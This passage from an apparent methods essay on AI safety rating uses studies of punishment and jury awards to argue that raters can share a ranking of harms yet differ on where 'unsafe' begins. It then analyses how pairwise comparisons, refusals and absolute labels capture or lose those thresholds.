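Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein presented the 12 scenarios in six pairs of similar seriousness and asked which offender should get more punishment. In four of the pairs, between 20% and 25% of people went against the majority. With a 75–25 split, two people picked at random agree only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, which is close to the 61% agreement on harmlessness comparisons in *BeaverTails*. Crowdworkers who often disagree about pairs of answers may therefore still share a broad order of harms.

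### Ranking offences and setting the endpoint

Jones and colleagues think people underestimate agreement about justice because they confuse two judgments. A society has to decide how severely to punish the worst case, whether by death, life imprisonment or fifteen years, and how to rank all other cases below it. Once the society has set that maximum, they argue, each offender's punishment follows from the ranking. A robber gets a certain number of years because that sentence falls between the burglar's and the murderer's, not because robbery naturally corresponds to that number. If the society lowers the maximum, the other sentences fall too.

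We can write the punishment that person $r$ gives to case $x$ as

$$\text{punishment}_r(x) = g_r\big(u(x)\big)$$

where $u(x)$ is the seriousness of the case, on which everyone agrees, and $g_r$ is a personal rule for turning seriousness into punishment. The rule never gives a more serious case less punishment. A threshold for "unsafe" is a very simple rule of this kind, with only two possible outputs.

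The buffet case comes closest to testing a threshold in this research. Robinson and Kurzban designed it as a borderline crime, and people disagreed about whether John should face any criminal liability. Yet Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) emphasise in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that nearly everyone ranked the case in about the same place. The disagreement was therefore almost entirely about the threshold. But this is only one case, and people probably find it easier to agree on the rank of something near the bottom than of something in the middle.

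The punishments people choose show a similar pattern. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein asked participants to choose a punishment for each scenario from thirty options, ranging from no liability to the death penalty. The table gives the range within two standard deviations of the average, which covers roughly 95% of answers, and the share of people who chose the most popular option.

| Scenario | Range of punishments | Share choosing the most popular |
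|---|---|---|
| Theft of pies | none to 4 years | 50% |
| Slap at a store | none to 7 years | 25% |
| Robbery and beating | none to 13 years | 18% |
| Death of a baby in a car | 2 weeks to death penalty | 15% |
| Rape and killing of a child | 15 years to death penalty | 66% |

These results suggest that agreeing on the sentence for the worst crime does not settle the sentences for lesser ones. Everyone chose from the same list of options, with the death penalty at the top, and two-thirds chose the same sentence for the worst crime, but participants' sentences for robbery still varied widely. Two people can rank crimes the same way and agree on the sentence for the worst one, yet differ on the rest if one reserves long sentences for killings and the other raises sentences steadily with severity. Similarly, raters who agree on the order of responses and on which is worst may still disagree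 about where "unsafe" begins.

Robinson (2013) notes in *Disagreements about Justice* that some people favour harsher punishment for all crimes, which can hide their agreement with lenient people about who deserves more punishment. These two groups correspond to strict and lenient raters. We can't tell from the ranges in the table how much of the spread comes from people who are consistently harsh or lenient. Some of it could also come from people who are harsh about robbery but lenient about car deaths, or who would pick a different sentence on another day.

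John Darley's article *Realism on Change in Moral Intuitions* (2010) distinguishes what counts as a crime from how serious a crime is and what sentence it deserves. The same distinction helps with safety labels, because a rater may think a response is quite harmful but still believe that blocking it is wrong. A "safe" label therefore need not mean that the rater sees little harm.

### Shared outrage, erratic awards

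Punitive damages offer another test. A US jury can order a company to pay them on top of compensation, to punish it and deter others. Critics had complained that the amounts were as unpredictable as a lottery. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, looked for the cause by surveying 899 people eligible for jury service about product liability cases. Exxon, which had an interest in the subject, paid for the survey. The same researchers reported the detailed statistics in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998).

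People rated how outrageous the company's conduct was and how severely to punish it, and also named a sum of money. Sunstein describes the ratings in *The outrage heuristic* (2024), a later account of this research. The outrage scale ran from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"), and the punishment scale ran from none to extremely severe. The researchers used a computer to combine individuals into imaginary juries of six or twelve and took each jury's median answer.

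One such jury's ratings predicted another's well. Juries made up entirely of men, women, rich people or poor people gave much the same ratings, and outrage closely tracked the wish to punish. But the dollar awards varied enormously. In Sunstein's illustration, a group that rates a case 4 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, and a group that rates a case 6 might award $1 million, $10 million or $100 million. So a company that one group rates 4 could pay ten times as much as a company that another group rates 6.

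The agreement on ratings is easy to overstate because taking the median of twelve people smooths out much of the disagreement between individuals. A developer who collects one or two labels per response doesn't get this smoothing. Sunstein and colleagues also found that people agreed more on how to rank cases than on how to rate them, so their ratings differed somewhat in level even on a scale with fixed ends.

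Kahneman's explanation for the erratic awards was that people had no reference point for dollars. When people rate the brightness of lights on a scale with no upper limit, they choose their own units and their numbers can't be compared. They agree much better once the experimenter tells them what number to give one particular light. Psychologists call that reference number a modulus. If each juror $r$ uses a private unit $k_r$, the award is

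$$D_r(x) = k_r\, f\big(u(x)\big), \qquad \log D_r(x) = \log k_r + \log f\big(u(x)\big)$$

where $f$ is a rising function that jurors share. On a logarithmic scale, the private unit just adds a constant to all of a juror's awards, much like level noise. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues had found that the logarithms of real awards were fairly predictable. Sunstein and colleagues agreed, but replied that plaintiffs and defendants live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars.

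Dollar awards resemble safe/unsafe labels in one respect, since in both cases people with similar views of a wrong can give very different answers. But there are several reasons not to treat a juror's private unit as a threshold:

- A juror has to invent a number, and the possible numbers have no upper limit. A rater only has to choose between two labels, so thresholds can't produce anything like the hundredfold differences in the awards.
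- Unlike safe/unsafe labels, the sums a juror gives to different cases reveal that juror's full ranking, provided the unit stays the same.
- Two equally outraged jurors may disagree about how much money it takes to hurt a large company. That is a disagreement about money and not about wrongdoing.
- A juror has little reason to defend an arbitrary unit and might readily adopt a reference award. A rater's threshold may reflect a considered view of how cautious a chatbot should be, and the rater may want to keep it after seeing where others draw the line.

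The erratic awards therefore show that people can agree about wrongs and still give very different answers, but we can't infer from them how much thresholds for "unsafe" vary. They support asking people for judgments they can make consistently. Sunstein and colleagues suggested that juries might rank cases and let others convert the rankings into dollars.

### How the setting moves a score

People who saw a case on its own tended to place it towards the middle of a bounded scale. Sunstein and colleagues found that this made much less difference than the use of dollars, but it matters for safety scores. Suppose a response would score 5 out of 6 when raters see it alongside others, and showing it alone moves the score halfway to the midpoint of 3, to 4. A developer who counts only scores above 4 as unsafe would then pass it, although raters still agree on which responses are worse. A mild response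 would move the other way, from 1 to 2.

Sunstein also argues that people judge how outrageous a case is by comparing it with others in the same category, so their judgments across categories form patterns they would reject if they saw the cases side by side. A rater might give a 5 to one of the worst insults and a 4 to moderately dangerous medical advice, but say the advice was worse when comparing the two directly. If raters score insults and medical advice in separate batches, their scores could therefore suggest that they disagree about the order of harms even when they would agree in a direct comparison.

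Discussion also changes ratings. In a later experiment with about 3,000 people, groups of six discussed a case and agreed on a punishment rating from 0 to 8. The group's verdict tended to be harsher than the median of its members' private ratings when that median was 4 or more, and more lenient when it was below 4. Dollar awards usually went up. For a case about a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 and the median jury award was $1 million. Safety raters who discuss a response until they agree may likewise reach a label more extreme than their original views, and their unanimity is not evidence that another panel would reach the same label.

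### Crimes outside the core

Robinson and Kurzban also studied 12 crimes that divide the public, including drunk driving, drug offences, late-term abortion and prostitution. People's rankings of these crimes varied widely, and many also disagreed about whether the acts were crimes at all. Robinson and colleagues report that 23.4% of participants would impose no liability for prostitution, 21.9% for marijuana use and 42.2% for bestiality, although all three scenarios were criminal under the law of the time. These percentages correspond to 15, 14 and 27 people out of 64, so the sample was probably small.

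Robinson and colleagues describe a continuum from a small "core" of wrongs on which people almost all agree to wrongs on which they increasingly disagree. Jones and Kurzban (2010), in *Intuitions of Punishment*, limit the core to physical harm, taking property, and deception in exchanges.

Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman objected in *Some Realism About Punishment Naturalism* (2010) that people disagree deeply about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are, even within these categories. Everyone condemns murder, but Americans disagree about whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer. They also disagree about whether a man who persists after a woman repeatedly says no is a rapist, and whether sharing digital songs is theft.

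In reply, Robinson and colleagues said that they had never claimed people agree about every case of murder or theft. They built the 24 scenarios using only principles they expected nearly everyone to accept, such as that injuring a person is worse than damaging property and that harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so carelessly. In one scenario, John steals a clock radio from a car. If he had stolen the ashes of the owner's father instead, people would have agreed less, because they value ashes differently. The study was meant to refute the view that people don't agree about any individual case. Robinson and colleagues also challenged their critics to get the same level of agreement using the contested crimes, and predicted that the critics would fail.

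Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, accepted that the scenarios measure something on which diverse people agree. But they argued that we can't learn much about contested cases from a method designed to leave out disputes about what counts as murder, rape or fraud.

This objection seems right about how far the result extends, but it doesn't make the result trivial. Robinson and colleagues define the core as whatever people agree on, so people agree about it by definition. But they chose the principles before collecting the rankings, and the rankings could have turned out differently. They showed that people who accept the same general principles also tend to rank particular cases alike, but not how many real cases those principles can settle.

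Even within the core, the order can change when people learn more about the offender. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein gave another 266 people the same pairs but added a fact to one case in each. In the original version, 25% thought the theft of a drill deserved more punishment than the theft of a microwave. When the description added that the drill thief had served time for a similar theft, 81% did. The majority also reversed in two other pairs, where the added facts were that one offender had completed anger management therapy and that another had vowed to offend again. The added facts made little difference to the pairs involving killings.

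People in this group still agreed with one another about as much as people who saw the original versions did, with a coefficient of 0.816. This counts somewhat against Monahan's doubts about culpability, since people given the same facts about an offender ranked the crimes similarly. But if half of them had assumed that the drill thief was a repeat offender and the other half had not, they would have appeared to disagree about the order of the crimes.

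### From crimes to AI responses

Raters of AI responses often have to make this kind of assumption. Robinson and Kurzban told people what John did, what he intended and what harm followed, but a rater who reads a chatbot's answer about robbery doesn't know who asked, whether that person will act on it or whether the plan would work. Ruth, Karl and Inge might agree completely about robbery, which belongs to the core, but Inge still ranks the answers differently because she expects different advice to be useful to a robber. Robinson similarly notes that ambiguous crime scenarios lead people to disagree about the facts even when they agree about blame. Telling raters more about the user and the likely result might bring their rankings closer together.

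Many responses also fall outside the core. Safety policies cover drugs and sexual content, which resemble the crimes that Robinson and Kurzban's participants ranked differently. They also cover stereotypes and medical advice, which these studies didn't test. Sunstein and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for sexual harassment or racial discrimination.

A mix of topics also makes ranking harder. In 1992 the legal scholar David Dolinko challenged anyone to rank a list of crimes that included attempted burglary, insider trading, killing someone by careless driving, bribing a mine inspector, possessing a small amount of cocaine, and burning a cross outside a Black family's home. A safety dataset with 14 categories of harm looks more like Dolinko's list than like Robinson and Kurzban's 24 crimes.

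The evidence suggests that raters are likely to agree on the order of responses that differ greatly in harm and concern violence, theft or fraud. Most will probably agree that a detailed murder plan is worse than a tip for sneaking food out of a buffet. The evidence gives much less reason to expect agreement on the order of several similar answers to one question, or on whether a racist joke is worse than bad advice about medication. Developers often need raters for these harder cases and should measure agreement on them separately, because a high rank correlation across a whole dataset could come almost entirely from the easy comparisons.

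## What a pairwise comparison records and what it loses

Ruth and Karl would both say that answer C is worse than answer B, but Ruth marks both answers unsafe and Karl marks both safe. Their comparison labels can't show that difference because, in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of each label depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, not on how high or low the scores are.

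### The threshold drops out

Written for harm, the model gives the chance that a rater judges response $x$ more harmful than response $y$ as

$$P(x \text{ more harmful than } y) = \sigma\big(u(x) - u(y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

where $u$ is harm severity. The rater's threshold $t_r$ does not appear. Fitting the model means maximising

$$\log L = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(u(x_i) - u(y_i)\big)$$

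where $x_i$ is the response that the rater found more harmful in comparison $i$. There is no $t_r$ here either, so every possible threshold fits the data equally well. Collecting a million more comparisons would pin down the differences in severity more precisely, but it would reveal nothing about where any rater draws the line.

An absolute label does depend on the threshold. If we allow for noise in the same way, the chance that rater $r$ flags $x$ is

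$$P(r \text{ flags } x) = \sigma\big(u(x) - t_r\big)$$

This is the comparison formula with the rater's threshold in place of the second response. A rater who labels a response is in effect comparing it with an imaginary response exactly at that threshold.

Suppose three responses have severities of −1, 0.5 and 2. A strict rater has a threshold of 0, and a lenient rater has a threshold of 1.5. If there is no noise in the labels, the strict rater flags the responses at 0.5 and 2, and the lenient rater flags only the one at 2.

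| Pair | Difference in severity | Chance that either rater picks the first as more harmful | Strict rater's labels | Lenient rater's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and low | 1.5 | 0.82 | unsafe, safe | safe, safe |
| High and middle | 1.5 | 0.82 | unsafe, unsafe | unsafe, safe |
| High and low | 3 | 0.95 | unsafe, safe | unsafe, safe |

The two raters have the same chance of each choice on every pair, but they give the middle response opposite labels. If they choose independently, they agree about the upper pair $0.82^2 + 0.18^2$, or 70%, of the time. Two strict raters or two lenient raters would agree just as often. High agreement on comparisons is therefore evidence that raters share an order of harms, but not that they agree about what is unsafe.

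In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), three AI models graded 20 others on mental health conversations and ranked them in almost the same order, with a Kendall's tau between 0.926 and 0.947. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, while those from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.045 and 0.032 below it. If a clinic accepted only models that scored at least 0.55, a typical model would pass with Gemini as the rater and fail with either of the others. The rankings are based on averages over many conversations, so the raters may have disagreed more about the order of single responses.

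### No fixed zero

Comparisons also leave the position of the whole scale open. If we add a constant $c$ to every severity, the differences stay the same:

$$\big(u(x) + c\big) - \big(u(y) + c\big) = u(x) - u(y)$$

Severities of 9, 10.5 and 12 would therefore fit the comparisons in the example just as well as −1, 0.5 and 2. But with those higher severities, raters with thresholds of 0 and 1.5 would both flag all three responses. So a developer who knew the two thresholds still could not apply them to scores learned from comparisons.

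Psychologists have long known that comparisons can show that a person likes one item more than another, but not whether the person finds either attractive (Bockenholt, 2004, *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*).

Reward models have a more serious version of the problem, because raters usually compare responses to the same prompt. The constant can then differ from prompt to prompt. If $u(p, x)$ is the score of response $x$ to prompt $p$, we can replace it with

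$$u'(p, x) = u(p, x) + c(p)$$

for any function $c$, and every within-prompt comparison keeps the same probability. A model could score answers about robbery between −1 and 2, and equally harmful answers about medication between 9 and 12, and still predict the comparisons perfectly. A filter with a single cut-off at 5 would then block all the medication answers and none of the robbery ones.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this result as a proposition and warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers need an extra calibration step to use the scores to block unsafe responses. That step requires information about what counts as unsafe, which is why the cost model in *BeaverTails* learned from safe/unsafe labels as well as rankings.

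Training on comparisons allows a reward model to learn which prompts have better responses, but does not require it to. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Subtracting from each model score the average score of other responses to the same prompt left the order within every prompt unchanged. But the top-scoring 30% of all responses were then worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores must therefore have contained some useful information about which prompts had better responses.

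Cut-offs still did not transfer well between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one part of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in another part, but 46% to 60% in the related dataset HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has different responses, which may be better, and this could explain part of the increase. Three of the six models had also learned from ratings, so comparison training can't be the only cause.

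Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then trained small models that differed only in whether the training included each prompt's average rating. The version trained without these averages ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% correct against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were 0.118 points worse. These results concern helpfulness, but a safety filter also applies one line to many prompts, and accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how well it will apply that line.

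### Pairs on the same side of the line

Two raters can give the same comparison label even when one finds both responses unsafe and the other finds neither unsafe, as Ruth and Karl do for B and C. Training on those labels pushes the chatbot towards B. Karl would be content with that, but Ruth would think the developers had rewarded an unsafe answer.

Raters often put both responses in a pair on the same side of the line for "unsafe". In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters compared two responses to a prompt and also recorded whether each was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% of the safety pairs, both were unsafe in 35%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Without the safety labels, the comparisons would not have distinguished the 47% from the 35%. Stricter raters with the same order of harms would have moved some pairs from the first group to the second while making the same choices.

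Meta left out any pair in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed that safer responses would also be better. The percentages therefore cover only the pairs it kept, and we can't use them to work out how often raters preferred the unsafe response to a safe one.

A comparison loses even more if the question isn't about harm. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked clinicians to choose the better of two AI answers to medical questions and to score each answer for harmlessness from −2 to +2. In 4% of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician gave the chosen answer a lower harmlessness score than the rejected one. In another 42% the scores were equal, so nearly half of the choices did not favour an answer the clinician had scored as safer.

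The length, clarity and completeness of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, although the two did not answer the same set of cases. Asking clinicians which answer is more harmful would reduce this problem, but their choices would still not show which answers they consider unsafe.

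A good fit to the comparisons doesn't prove that the scores measure harm. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the Bradley–Terry model can perfectly represent a rater's habit of favouring concise answers or familiar formats.

### Why developers use comparisons anyway

Comparisons do have an advantage when the aim is to learn an order. Jigsaw, a Google team, had previously asked people to label comments from Wikipedia discussion pages as toxic or not, then taken the majority vote. For a 2021 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle, it switched to pairs because each person "may have their own bar for toxicity". Expert raters marked the more harmful comment in each pair according to their own idea of toxicity. Contestants scored about 14,000 comments, and Jigsaw ranked the entries by how often their scores put a pair in the same order as the raters did.

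Das, Saha and Das (2022) report in *Which one is more toxic?* that the winning entry agreed with the raters 81.39% of the time. They also looked at the 100 pairs on which their best model contradicted the human choice most strongly. They thought the human choice was wrong in 68, the model was wrong in 3, and the two comments were equally toxic in 29. This is only their own opinion of some extreme cases, but it suggests that forced choices contain a fair amount of noise. Jigsaw also warned that people often choose at random when neither comment is toxic.

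The contest supplied no training data, so Das and colleagues used older datasets with absolute labels. One recorded the share of raters who called each comment toxic, insulting, threatening and so on. A model trained on those shares ordered 77.7% of the test pairs as the raters did. This makes sense if raters have different thresholds, since only the strictest would label a mild insult toxic, while nearly all would label a vicious one toxic. Researchers can therefore recover an order of harms from many raters' absolute labels, but they cannot recover the raters' thresholds from comparisons. A winning entry could sort comments from innocuous to outrageous, but a moderator would still have to decide which ones to remove.

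Whether people agree more when they compare is also less clear than Jigsaw implied. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 students judged 720 pairs of chatbot responses, half of them from a dataset about harmlessness. Each student scored responses singly from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same responses in pairs. Agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons.

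If different thresholds had been the main cause of disagreement, comparisons should have produced clearly more agreement. But the students judged overall quality rather than harm, and their instructions were deliberately vague, so they may have differed mostly over what makes a response good. Only about a quarter of the items with the sharpest disagreements in one format had equally sharp disagreements in the other, so a developer who switches to comparisons may exchange one set of disputed items for another.

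### Simulated raters with different thresholds

Narimanzadeh and colleagues used simulated raters to test the case for comparisons. They created 512 items whose true strength, such as how toxic they were, followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An item counted as truly toxic if its strength was above 0. The 100 raters had personal thresholds that varied around 0, and each perceived the items slightly differently.

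In the majority-vote method, three random raters labelled each item and the majority decided. In the comparison method, raters judged random pairs, and the researchers combined the results with the Elo system used in chess. Every item starts with a rating of 0. When item $A$ meets item $B$, its rating changes by

$$k(S_A - E_A), \qquad E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if the rater finds $A$ more toxic, 0 if less toxic, and one half for a tie. $E_A$ is the result that the current ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ predict, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, and $k$ sets the size of the steps. $B$'s rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The comparison method labelled an item toxic if its final rating was above 0.

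Narimanzadeh and colleagues then varied one feature of the raters at a time and compared the two methods by F1 score:

- The more the raters' thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to majority votes. In one test with widely spread thresholds, comparisons still did better when the majority vote used as many as 13 raters per item and both methods used the same number of judgments.
- When raters perceived items more differently, the methods did about equally well with equal numbers of judgments. Comparisons pulled ahead when the researchers added more of them but kept three votes per item. The pattern was similar when some raters answered at random.
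- When raters could not tell similar items apart, comparisons at first improved, because raters could declare a tie and so bring two ratings closer together. They got worse once raters could no longer distinguish even quite different items.

Pairwise ranking needs fewer comparisons than many people had assumed. If every item is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, $N$. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for the same accuracy grew only in proportion to $N \log N$.

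These results support using comparisons to rank items. With only three votes per item, a label depends heavily on whether the item happened to get strict or lenient raters, and comparisons remove that dependence. But the way the simulation turned ratings into labels eliminated the threshold problem. Each Elo comparison moves points from one item to another, so the average rating is always 0. "Toxic" therefore means "more toxic than the average item in the pool", and no rater's threshold affects where that line falls.

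In the earlier example, adding one response can move the line even if no rater changes their mind. The three responses have an average severity of 0.5, so the middle response lies exactly on the line. If we add a fourth response with a severity of −2.5, the average drops to −0.25 and the middle response becomes unsafe. If we add one with a severity of 3.5 instead, the average rises to 1.25 and the middle response becomes safe.

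The method worked in the simulation because the true line, the average item and the average rater's threshold were all at 0. If the average rater's threshold had been 1, the comparison method would have labeled as toxic most of the items between 0 and 1, which made up about 34% of the pool, although the average rater would have passed them. In real pools, these points may not coincide. A set of ordinary chatbot conversations may contain hardly any unsafe responses, and a set of attempts to get bomb-making instructions may contain mostly unsafe ones, but cutting at the average would label a sizeable share of either set "unsafe".

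The researchers also tried the method on 41 real Twitter conversations about climate topics, asking raters which of two conversations showed more disagreement. They called a conversation controversial if its rating was above the set's median, so about half were controversial by definition.

Removing differences in threshold is useful if those differences are only a nuisance. But a developer who wants to know whether raters agree about what is unsafe needs to know where they draw the line as well as how they rank harms.

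### Refusals as reference points

We can learn something about a rater's threshold from a comparison that includes a refusal, but only if we ask which response the chatbot should give. Ruth and Karl both rank the refusal, answer A, as the least harmful of the four. If we ask whether A or B is more harmful, they will both say B. If we ask which one the chatbot should give, Ruth will probably choose the refusal, while Karl might choose B.

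*SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, quotes two pairs that illustrate the difference. In one, a user asks the chatbot to swear at a friend. The preferred response declines and the rejected one is a stream of abuse, which suggests that the abuse crossed the rater's line for "unsafe". In the other, a user asks for some rude things to say, and both responses comply, one more crudely than the other. The rater preferred the milder list, but might have preferred a refusal to either.

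Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build this idea into the choice itself by letting raters reject every response on offer. In their model, a rater chooses response $i$ out of $J$ responses to prompt $p$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(p,\,i)}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(p,\,j)}}$$

and rejects them all with probability $1/(1 + \sum_j e^{R(p,\,j)})$. $R(p, i)$ is the value of the response minus the value of rejecting everything. The option to reject always has a score of 0, so the scale now has a fixed zero and nobody can add a constant without changing the probabilities. A response with a positive score is acceptable and one with a negative score is not. With only one response on offer, the choice is simply an absolute label under another name.

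The model assumes that the line for acceptance varies between prompts but not between raters, so it estimates one line per prompt for the whole group. To estimate Ruth's and Karl's lines separately, we would have to let the line vary between raters too and have enough rejections from each. The model also assumes that choices to reject are as noisy as choices between responses.

Rho and Lee tested the approach on continuations of film reviews, with positive sentiment standing in for quality. Picking the best of 32 candidates with their reward model let through 210 unacceptable texts over 1,000 prompts, compared with 104 when there was only one candidate. Generating the candidates in two batches of 16, and accepting one only if it scored above a raised threshold, cut the number to 63. But all the raters' choices were simulated using the same model that Rho and Lee then fitted, so the test shows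 only that the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

Developers sometimes collect this information and then discard it. Rho and Lee point out that raters for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark a pair as having no valid response, but the dataset's creators removed those pairs before training.

An actual refusal is harder to interpret than a "reject all" button, because it is also less helpful than an answer. If we set the harm of the refusal to zero, we can write

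$$P(r \text{ prefers the refusal to } x) = \sigma\big(u(x) - b_r(x)\big)$$

where $b_r(x)$ is the value that rater $r$ places on the extra help in $x$, in the same units as harm. The rater switches to the refusal when harm outweighs help. This switching point equals the threshold $t_r$ only if we assume that the rater calls a response unsafe exactly when they would rather see a refusal.

That assumption can easily fail. A rater may think some advice about chest pain is unsafe but still better than a bare "I can't help with that". Another may prefer a refusal to a harmless answer that rambles. A rater who seldom chooses refusals could be lenient about harm or just dislike unhelpful chatbots, and we can't tell which from these comparisons alone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about comparisons in general because, without further restrictions, the same choices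 can reflect what raters value, what they notice or what they favour by default.

Comparing many responses, across many prompts, with one fixed reference response $x_0$ puts all the scores on a common scale. But the probability is still $\sigma(u(x) - u(x_0))$, which contains no threshold, so we learn about a rater's line for "unsafe" only if we also know which side of it $x_0$ falls on. If Ruth has called $x_0$ unsafe and finds $x$ more harmful, she should call $x$ unsafe too, but if she finds $x$ less harmful, it could fall on either side of her line.

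In the rankings that Atil and colleagues collected, harmless replies were given a 0. These zeros are absolute labels, so Atil and colleagues could report that 49% to 61% of each small model's replies were harmful, which ranks alone could not have shown. The zeros also changed the meaning of the other numbers. A 1 marks the least harmful reply in "1, 2, 3" but the most harmful in "0, 0, 1", so ordinary rank correlations could not be used.

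Sometimes a model's designers, rather than raters, draw the line in a set of comparisons. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a reward model for legal questions. Its designers decided that declining to answer should beat any attempted answer if the documents provided did not contain the answer, and should lose if they did. A model trained on those pairs learns the designers' rule for when to abstain.

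Ordinary comparison data may also contain too few refusals to show each rater's threshold. In the clinicians' comparisons, whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere explained almost none of the choices, but only about 1.5% of the answers were refusals. A developer would do better to collect some absolute labels as well and fit one model to both kinds of data.

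## What an absolute label records and what shifts it

Ruth marks answer B unsafe and Karl marks it safe. We can see where they differ because both labelled the same answer and we know who gave which label. Developers often keep only a count of how many raters marked each answer unsafe, or collect one label per answer. A disagreement about where to draw the line for "unsafe" can then look like a disagreement about which answers are worse.

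### Flag share as a distribution of thresholds

Suppose, as before, that all raters share one order of harms and never mislabel a response. The share of raters who flag response $x$ is then the share whose thresholds $t_r$ lie below its severity $u(x)$:

$$\text{flag share of } x = F\big(u(x)\big), \qquad F(s) = \text{share of raters with } t_r < s$$

If five raters have thresholds at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a response with a severity of 3.5 lies above three of them, so 60% of the raters flag it. All five agree that its severity is 3.5 and disagree only about whether that is harmful enough to count as unsafe. A majority vote would label the response unsafe, but the two raters who passed it didn't misjudge it.

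A 60% flag share sometimes reflects doubt about how harmful the response is. Three raters might find a response vicious and two find it harmless, or all five might be so unsure that each would flag it three times out of five. We can't tell which from the flag share alone, but a second response that also gets 60% can help. If the raters share an order and make no mistakes, the same three people must have flagged both responses. If a different three flagged the second one, the two responses form a crossing pair.

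Flag shares also distort differences in severity. Responses at severity 3.1 and 3.9 both get 60%, because no rater's threshold lies between them, while responses at 3.9 and 4.1 get 60% and 80%. Everything above 5 gets 100%. A classifier trained to predict flag shares therefore learns how many raters object to a response, which is only a rough guide to how severe the harm is.

An experiment on colour shows the same effect in real judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked 51 people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue. Without feedback, people drew the line for "blue" in different places, so the overall share of "blue" answers rose only gradually along the range. When the experimenters told people after each dot whether they were right, their lines moved closer together and the share rose more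 steeply. People were no better at telling the colours apart with feedback, so the gradual rise came from the differences between their lines.

### Why raters must label the same responses

Suppose each response goes to only one of the five raters, drawn at random each time. Response X has a severity of 2.5, so 40% of the raters would flag it, and response Y has a severity of 3.5, so 60% would. The table compares these separate draws with having one random rater label both responses.

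| Labels | A separate random draw for each response | One random rater for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 24% | 40% |
| Only Y unsafe | 36% | 20% |
| Only X unsafe | 16% | 0% |
| Both safe | 24% | 40% |

If the rater for each response is drawn separately, there is a $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ chance that X gets flagged and Y gets passed. Anyone who saw only those two labels would think X was worse, although all five raters think Y is worse. When the two labels differ, they give the wrong order 31% of the time. This error can't happen when one rater labels both responses.

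We need at least one response that both raters have labelled to learn who is stricter. If the first rater flags it and the second passes it, then $t_1 < u(x) \le t_2$, so the first rater is stricter, whatever the severity is. We need at least two shared responses to learn that their orders differ, because a crossing pair uses both raters' labels on both responses. If two raters share no responses, their labels can't rule out a shared order, because we can always place everything each rater flagged above that rater's threshold and everything they passed below it.

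Random assignment is a partial substitute, because it lets us compare how often raters flag. But raters can flag equally often and still disagree a lot, as Karl and Inge did. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a language model, Zephyr, that labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, exactly the share in the reference labels, but missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones. These figures give a value of only 0.44 for both kappa and $H$. Moving Zephyr's threshold in either direction would reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

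Raters don't all have to label every item. For *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) needed ratings of how ethical 381 short research proposals were. Each of 361 online raters judged one of six sets of 61 proposals, plus 15 proposals that everyone rated. Those 15 are anchor items, which many or all raters judge and which researchers can use to place the raters on one scale.

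Anchor items have to be spread across the range of thresholds. An anchor at 3.5 separates the raters with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3 from the other two, but it doesn't separate the raters within either group. To separate all five, we would need anchors at about 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A response that every rater flags or every rater passes doesn't help tell them apart.

Developers often discard the most useful responses. To build a multilingual safety test, *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models check each item against a written rule and kept only the items that at least four models labeled the same way. This makes sense for producing clear test labels, but if our five raters followed the same procedure, they would discard every response with a severity between 2 and 4. The raters with thresholds at 2, 3 and 4 would then give identical labels to the remaining responses,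 and nobody could tell these raters apart.

### Severity, threshold and slips in one label

In the model that allows for slips, a rater has a 73% chance of flagging a response one unit above their threshold and a 27% chance of flagging a response one unit below it. The 73% applies whether the severity is 3 and the threshold is 2, or the severity is 1 and the threshold is 0. A single "unsafe" label might therefore come from a harmful response, a strict rater or a slip.

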